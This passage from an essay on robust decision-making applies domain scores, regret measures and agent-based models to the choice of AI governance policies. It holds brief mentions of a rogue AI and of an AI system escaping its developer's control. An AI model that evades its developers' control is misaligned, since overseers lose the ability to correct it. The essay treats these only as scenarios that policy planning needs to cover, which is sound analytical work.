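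A less drastic check is to report the worst rating and the average shortfall beside each score. The shortfall is how far a policy's rating falls below the threshold, or zero if it passes. At a threshold of 60, the original average shortfalls are 11.3 for licensing, 9.4 for transparency rules and 20.6 for voluntary commitments. Including the −1,000 raises the average for transparency rules to 135.6.

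### Adding an option can change the winner

Mogensen and Thorstad compare rules for choosing under uncertainty with voting systems, treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's original rule then corresponds to plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which each voter may vote for every option they find acceptable. The threshold version also works like approval voting if each scenario is a voter.

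Plurality voting suffers from vote-splitting. In one example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If the ballot instead offers two combined policies with different subsidies, the 60 per cent may divide evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, most supporters of one combined policy would also approve of the other, so the tax alone would not benefit from the split.

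Vote-splitting is a serious problem for policy analysis because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many variants as they like. In the AI table, voluntary commitments are the best or joint best policy in four scenarios and licensing in three. If analysts list two versions of voluntary commitments, each slightly better than the other in two of those four scenarios, licensing wins a count of first places. With a fixed threshold of 60, adding the second version does not change any other policy's score.

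Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard for approval stays the same when other options are added or removed. A threshold on regret fails this condition, because regret depends on the best alternative. Suppose the government counts a policy as acceptable when its regret is at most 10. Transparency rules pass in six scenarios, licensing in five and voluntary commitments in four. Suppose the government then adds a fourth policy, safety support for small developers. When growth is slow and computing power is diffuse, this policy rates 90 if governments cooperate and 80 if they do not. It rates 0 in the other six scenarios. It passes in two scenarios, but it raises the best rating in both, so transparency rules now fail there. They drop to four passes, and licensing wins with five.

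Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed threshold over the regret measures common in RDM. They cite Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), who justified using regret on the grounds that decision-makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". Mogensen and Thorstad accept that this has some force but give much more weight to avoiding spoilers.

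They also argue that catastrophes call for an absolute standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it turned out that nothing could have prevented it, and regret was therefore zero. Likewise, licensing has no regret in the worst AI scenario because it is the best available policy there, but a government would still want to know that it rates only 20. This argument seems stronger than the one from appearances, at least where survival is at stake. Regret remains useful for comparing policies once everyone knows how bad the scenario is.

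A fixed threshold prevents spoilers only if officials don't adjust it to suit the options. But the Swedish forest planner found that seeing the range of results first helped to avoid unrealistic thresholds. A government could address both concerns by looking at trial results before it sets the threshold, then keeping it fixed when someone proposes a new policy.

Even a fixed threshold may not be the best answer. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that approval voting could be better than plurality voting and still be worse than some other system that needs no threshold. One alternative is to compare the policies in pairs. In the AI table, transparency rules do better than licensing in five of the eight scenarios. They do better than voluntary commitments in four, worse in three, and tie in one. Transparency rules therefore win both comparisons without any definition of "good enough", although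 each scenario still counts equally.

### How often robustness measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters by applying ten measures, including maximin, maximax, minimax regret and Laplace's rule, to three water problems that earlier researchers had modelled.

| Problem | Options | Scenarios | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply in southern Adelaide, Australia | 72 | 125 | Reliable supply |
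| Water releases from Lake Como, Italy | 19 | 28 | Flood protection; irrigation |
| Flood defence on the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta | 11 | 3,000 | Less damage; fewer casualties |

For each pair of measures and each aim, they calculated how often the two measures ranked a pair of options in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree about half the time. Agreement ranged from 6 per cent, nearly a reversal, to 100 per cent.

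Laplace's rule and minimax regret ranked at least 89 per cent of pairs of options the same way for every aim. Maximin and maximax did so for only 49 per cent of pairs for Adelaide's water supply but 95 per cent for damage on the Waas. Measures of the shape of an option's results, such as how sharply they peak, often gave different rankings from measures of how good the results are. McPhail and colleagues concluded that the last step of the calculation, in which a measure combines the results into one number, matters most. The options also matter. In Adelaide, many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal while other measures could still rank them in order.

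The domain criterion was not among the ten measures in this test. It might often agree with Laplace's rule, its closest relative, but that would depend on the threshold.

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*. They planned 50 years of water supply for Sussex North in England under 288 scenarios, pairing each of 72 supply scenarios with each of 4 demand scenarios. A plan passed in a scenario if its risk of a water shortage was no higher than the system's risk over the previous 50 years. One of their two methods measured robustness as the share of scenarios passed, which is the same as the domain score. The other, info-gap decision theory, starts from a central scenario and works outwards through neighbouring ones until the plan fails in every direction.

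The info-gap method led to more expensive plans at every level of robustness. Its plans often started with a large new reservoir, whereas those with high domain scores tended to start with a cheaper scheme to reuse treated waste water. Roach and colleagues traced the higher cost to the way info-gap searches outward through the scenarios. If a plan fails in one scenario, that can block the search from reaching others in which it would have passed. The two methods also generated their plans differently, but the researchers thought this had little effect. Their results support using the simple share of scenarios a plan passes when planners cannot clearly rank scenarios by severity.

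*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* reaches a similar conclusion about water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Different ways of generating plans, sampling scenarios and measuring robustness led to substantially different choices. The paper recommends that analysts use a satisficing measure with several requirements, and that they set those requirements carefully with the people affected.

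*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a more recent paper on climate policy, compares its minimax-regret policy with one that maximizes average welfare when all 100 model structures are equally likely. The minimax-regret policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years before the other policy. Emitting too much usually causes more regret than emitting too little. When total emissions missed the best level by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret was about four times as high for emitting too much as for emitting too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high.

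The policy with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. This is surprising because, with equal weights and the same welfare scale and list of options, the option with the smallest average regret must also have the highest average welfare, since the best achievable result in each scenario is the same for all options. The researchers optimized the equal-weights policy separately instead of picking it from their 100 candidates, so the two policies may differ because they came from different sets of options or because of how welfare was measured. The researchers did not test a domain score.

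Analysts can run the classical rules on the same table as the domain criterion with almost no extra work. In the AI example, transparency rules also rank first under Laplace's rule and minimax regret. Their largest regret is 20, compared with 35 for licensing and 45 for voluntary commitments. Licensing ranks first under maximin, and voluntary commitments rank first under maximax. Other rules besides the domain criterion therefore support transparency rules, but a government that cares most about the worst scenario has reason to choose licensing.

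## What it takes to score AI governance choices

RAND has applied Robust Decision Making to one part of AI policy, the economics of automation. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of scenarios. The scenarios differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much production tasks complement one another. The model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over human work, from vertical automation, which improves processes machines already carry out.

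One of Sytsma's measures is robustness, meaning "the probability of achieving desired outcomes across scenarios". If every scenario has the same weight, this is the same as a domain score. The best packages for every objective included strong incentives for vertical automation. Higher growth targets could be reached only with more specific policies and under more specific technological conditions. Whether a government should also strongly encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own.

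These findings identify two quantities to watch, which is useful even to someone who distrusts the scores. But Sytsma calls for better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart in a firm or industry. Until these exist, a government would struggle to subsidize one kind without the other.

Sytsma's goals were growth and equality. No published study seems to have computed a domain score for AI safety rules such as licensing or mandatory testing, although advocates of these methods have called for such work since 2023.

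### Policy tests that stop short of a score

Other researchers look for AI policies that suit several futures but don't count the futures in which each policy meets a threshold. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps on which the United States could build a fuller strategy. In policy writing, a no-regret step is usually one worth taking whichever future arrives. It may still have regret in the decision theorist's sense, because another step might have done better. It resembles an option with a domain score of 1 at a fairly low threshold. Steps acceptable in every future are likely to be modest, so they may leave the most contested choices open.

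In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make robustness the aim of their whole strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Avoiding disaster is close to maximin, and keeping options open recalls the ratio that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed in 1972.

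*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 proposal from the AI Futures Project, sets a lower bar. The group, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, wants anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. In effect, the proposer must show that the policy's domain score is above zero. When the group tried this on its own plan for the United States and China to pause AI development, it realized that a robust agreement would need verification technology that mostly did not exist. It then added a crash programme for verification earlier in the scenario. A table of passes and fails could easily hide such a gap, since an analyst might rate the pause on the assumption that someone can enforce it. The group also warns that people who write a detailed scenario may become overconfident in it, and recommends policies that would work in many other scenarios.

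Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, borrows RDM's idea of testing strategies in hundreds of plausible futures. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry rather than computing a score. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a shared library of scenarios. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it would commit.

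The domain criterion requires a rating for each policy option in each scenario, and some published tables contain part of this information. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rates nine strategies on feasibility and on their effects on key risks, but gives overall ratings rather than one for each scenario. *From foresight to execution*, from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, estimates how three futures would affect six national security interests, but does not rate policy options.

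To produce those ratings, analysts would have to settle the uncertain factors, the options, the thresholds and the model.

### Uncertainties that informed people dispute

The pace of progress is an obvious candidate. In a discussion written up by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants gave widely varying estimates of when AGI will arrive, though several noted that experts now expect it sooner than they once did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds similar divisions over jobs. One camp expects technical limits and slow adoption by businesses to hold AI back, another expects AI to create large numbers of new jobs, and a third fears that it will replace some jobs entirely. Economic forecasts range from stagnation to explosive growth. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) traces this range to three assumptions whose predictions researchers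 can already test, so part of the uncertainty may shrink while a government is still deciding.

The spread of computing power matters because a rule that binds a few large companies may not reach many small ones. People also disagree about a related question, how easily others can copy a breakthrough. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Turkish website Kritik Bakış, combines that question with whether progress will accelerate or level off and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Together the three questions produce eight futures, the same number as in the invented table of AI policies.

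How rivals will behave is just as contested. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says American national security circles expect a sprint that the first country to build AGI will win, but it predicts a marathon to spread AI through the economy. The Federation of American Scientists' participants also cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. A model that includes only the sprint would favour policies designed for a sprint.

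Ready-made scenarios are a useful source of factors, but analysts cannot always score a policy by counting the scenarios in which it passes. The UK Government Office for Science built the five narratives in *AI Scenarios 2030* from six critical uncertainties, and says the real future will include elements of all five. Because the narratives overlap, a policy that passes in four of them has not passed in a 0.8 share of the possible futures. An analyst could instead give each of the six uncertainties two values, which makes 64 separate scenarios, and then remove any impossible combinations.

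The weights given to projections can matter as much as the choice of which projections to list. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* assigns probabilities of 5 per cent to a plateau in AI capabilities, 50 per cent to continued progress and 45 per cent to accelerated progress. A measure that works only if progress continues or accelerates passes in two of these three projections, and so does a measure that works only if progress continues or plateaus. If the projections are weighted equally, both measures have a domain score of 0.67. With the institute's probabilities, the first scores 0.95 and the second 0.55.

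### Options precise enough to simulate

"License powerful AI" is too vague to model. The analyst has to know which developers need a licence, what tests they must pass, who checks the results, what happens to a company that refuses, and when the rule takes effect. The AI Futures Project gives the similar example of a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI, which may express little more than approval of democracy until someone describes how it would work.

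A policy that changes over time also needs a trigger, a response and a realistic delay between them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal capability levels meant to trigger stronger safeguards. These commitments mostly concern each company's own models, so an analyst would have to guess how governments and competitors would respond. Filings in Mengesha's registry would replace some of these guesses with stated plans, though actors might not carry them out.

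### Thresholds for harm, cost and liberty

Suppose a government wants to avoid any AI accident that kills more than 1,000 people before 2040, give up no more than 0.2 percentage points of annual growth, and require no licence for research on small models. All three thresholds are measurable, but the one for harm is hard to use because disasters depend partly on chance. The same policy in the same scenario may meet it in one simulation run and fail it in the next, so the analyst has to decide what probability of disaster is acceptable within a scenario.

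Low probabilities take many runs to estimate. An analyst who sees no disaster in n runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability of disaster is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs of each policy in each scenario, or nine million runs for three policies in 1,000 scenarios. This confidence extends only to the model's behaviour, since a model that leaves out a cause of disaster will never produce disasters from that cause.

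Cost is easier to model than safety, which can bias the results. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy in which AI assists people with one in which AI agents work autonomously. It estimates that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the benefits outside the model, such as safety and stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP. Officials can use this range as a break-even figure. But if they set a threshold for growth and none for safety, their criteria would favour autonomous AI before they ran any scenarios.

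Better forecasts would not settle what the thresholds should be. In *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) distinguish deep uncertainty about how the world works from normative uncertainty, in which people disagree about values and priorities. How much liberty to give up for safety is a question of values, so elected officials have a better claim to answer it than modellers or AI companies. Analysts can help by computing separate scores using the thresholds of each group the policy affects.

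### A model that links policy to outcome

The hardest requirement to meet is a model that calculates what a policy would do in a given scenario. Formal models cover parts of the problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between countries and finds that shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. To score a licensing law, an analyst would also need to know how its specific terms change what companies do.

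Advocates of applying RDM to AI governance favour an agent-based model. This is a computer simulation in which many separate actors, called agents, follow their own rules and affect one another. The agents might be AI developers, regulators, rival governments and members of the public, and perhaps advanced AI systems themselves. A simple version could repeat four steps for every simulated month:

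1. Developers divide their money between making AI more capable and making it safer, given the law and their competitors' progress.
2. Capabilities grow at a rate set by the scenario, and accidents occur with a probability that depends on capabilities and safeguards.
3. The public and the regulators react to the accidents they can see, and the regulators tighten or relax the rules.
4. Developers comply, evade the rules or move abroad, while rival governments copy the rules or try to profit from them.

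After perhaps fifteen simulated years, the analyst checks the results against the thresholds, then repeats the simulation for every policy and scenario. The simulation can produce events that nobody wrote into it, such as a race that starts because each developer expects the others to cut corners. A model that treats each sector as a single average actor might not produce such a race.

But someone has to write the rules that the agents follow, and one doubtful rule can determine the score. Suppose licensing halves the risk from every developer that stays in the country and does nothing about those that leave. If a share m of the risk moves abroad, licensing cuts the total by 0.5 × (1 − m). If the threshold is a cut of at least 30 per cent, licensing passes when m is at most 0.4. With no data on m, an analyst who samples it evenly from 0 to 1 gets a domain score of 0.4, while one who thinks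 that at most half the risk could move, and samples evenly from 0 to 0.5, gets 0.8.

Some evidence on behaviour comes from RAND exercises in which experts play senior US officials during an AI crisis. In the one described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A model in which officials always know the cause would therefore make them too decisive. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which uncertainty also undermined cooperation. Joint investment in avoiding a catastrophic threshold collapsed when players did not know where it lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

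Language models could also play the agents. In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues propose a policy simulator of this kind and plan to include measures of robustness. They cite research in which AI agents used interviews with 1,052 people to predict those people's survey answers, and did so 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive for opinions, but it is little evidence that such agents could predict whether a company would move abroad to avoid a licence.

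Water planners can test a model against decades of river flows, but no comparable records exist for regulating AI systems far more capable than today's. Analysts could check parts of an AI policy model against past evidence, such as how companies responded to earlier safety laws, but the model as a whole can still be wrong even if each part is plausible.

### Trying now or waiting

One reason to try is that governments will make these decisions anyway. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* accepts that nobody can know AI's exact course, and concludes that policymakers should assess and debate competing strategies. Planners who insist on an agreed forecast risk what Mengesha calls gridlock, while those who pick one without agreement risk overconfidence. With a shared model, officials can at least see whether they disagree about the pace of AI, the behaviour of companies or the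 harm they would tolerate. They can also change an assumption as evidence arrives and rerun the model, which is hard to do when assumptions are unstated.

The most serious objection, apart from the lack of a validated model, is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Mengesha describes an AI system that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, a case for which company policies have no explicit trigger. Such omissions could change a ranking. Suppose one policy leads another by d on the listed scenarios, and the missing ones would make up a share u of the complete set. At worst, the leader fails in all the missing scenarios and its rival passes in all of them, so the lead is certain to survive only if u is less than d/(1 + d). A lead of 0.1 is secure only if the analysts have missed less than about 9 per cent of the complete set, which they have no way to verify. Reporting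 a score of 0.83 instead of "most scenarios" would therefore suggest more precision than they have.

Policies that adapt to warning signs reduce the problem only if the signs come early. If AI capabilities double every six months and a law takes eighteen months to pass, capabilities will be eight times greater by the time it passes. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. An early trigger avoids some of the delay. But Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, and that missed alarms let harm build up.

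These objections are stronger against ranking policies than against building models. Take the claim that licensing misses its target if more than 40 per cent of the risk moves abroad. It doesn't depend on how many scenarios the analyst ran, and critics can dispute it directly. A sensible start would be to score a narrow rule that a government can reverse, such as compulsory reporting of AI accidents. Within a year or two, officials could compare the model's results with what happened. A score for an international treaty on AGI would rest on far more guesses, and a mistake would do more harm.

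### What to publish with a score

Anyone who publishes a domain score for an AI policy should disclose:

- the full terms of each option, including its triggers and the assumed delay before anyone acts
- the uncertain factors, their ranges and weights, and any known possibilities left out
- each threshold, who chose it, and whether they had already seen the results
- the model's code, with a note of which rules come from data and which from judgement
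- who paid for the work and who stands to gain from the policy
- how the ranking changes with other thresholds and weights, and the worst outcome of each option
- the conditions under which the preferred option fails

The headline should include the most important of these. In the example of developers moving abroad, "licensing scores 0.8" would mislead most readers. A fairer summary would be that licensing cuts risk enough unless more than 40 per cent of that risk moves abroad, that the score of 0.8 assumes at most half can move, and that nobody has measured how much would.
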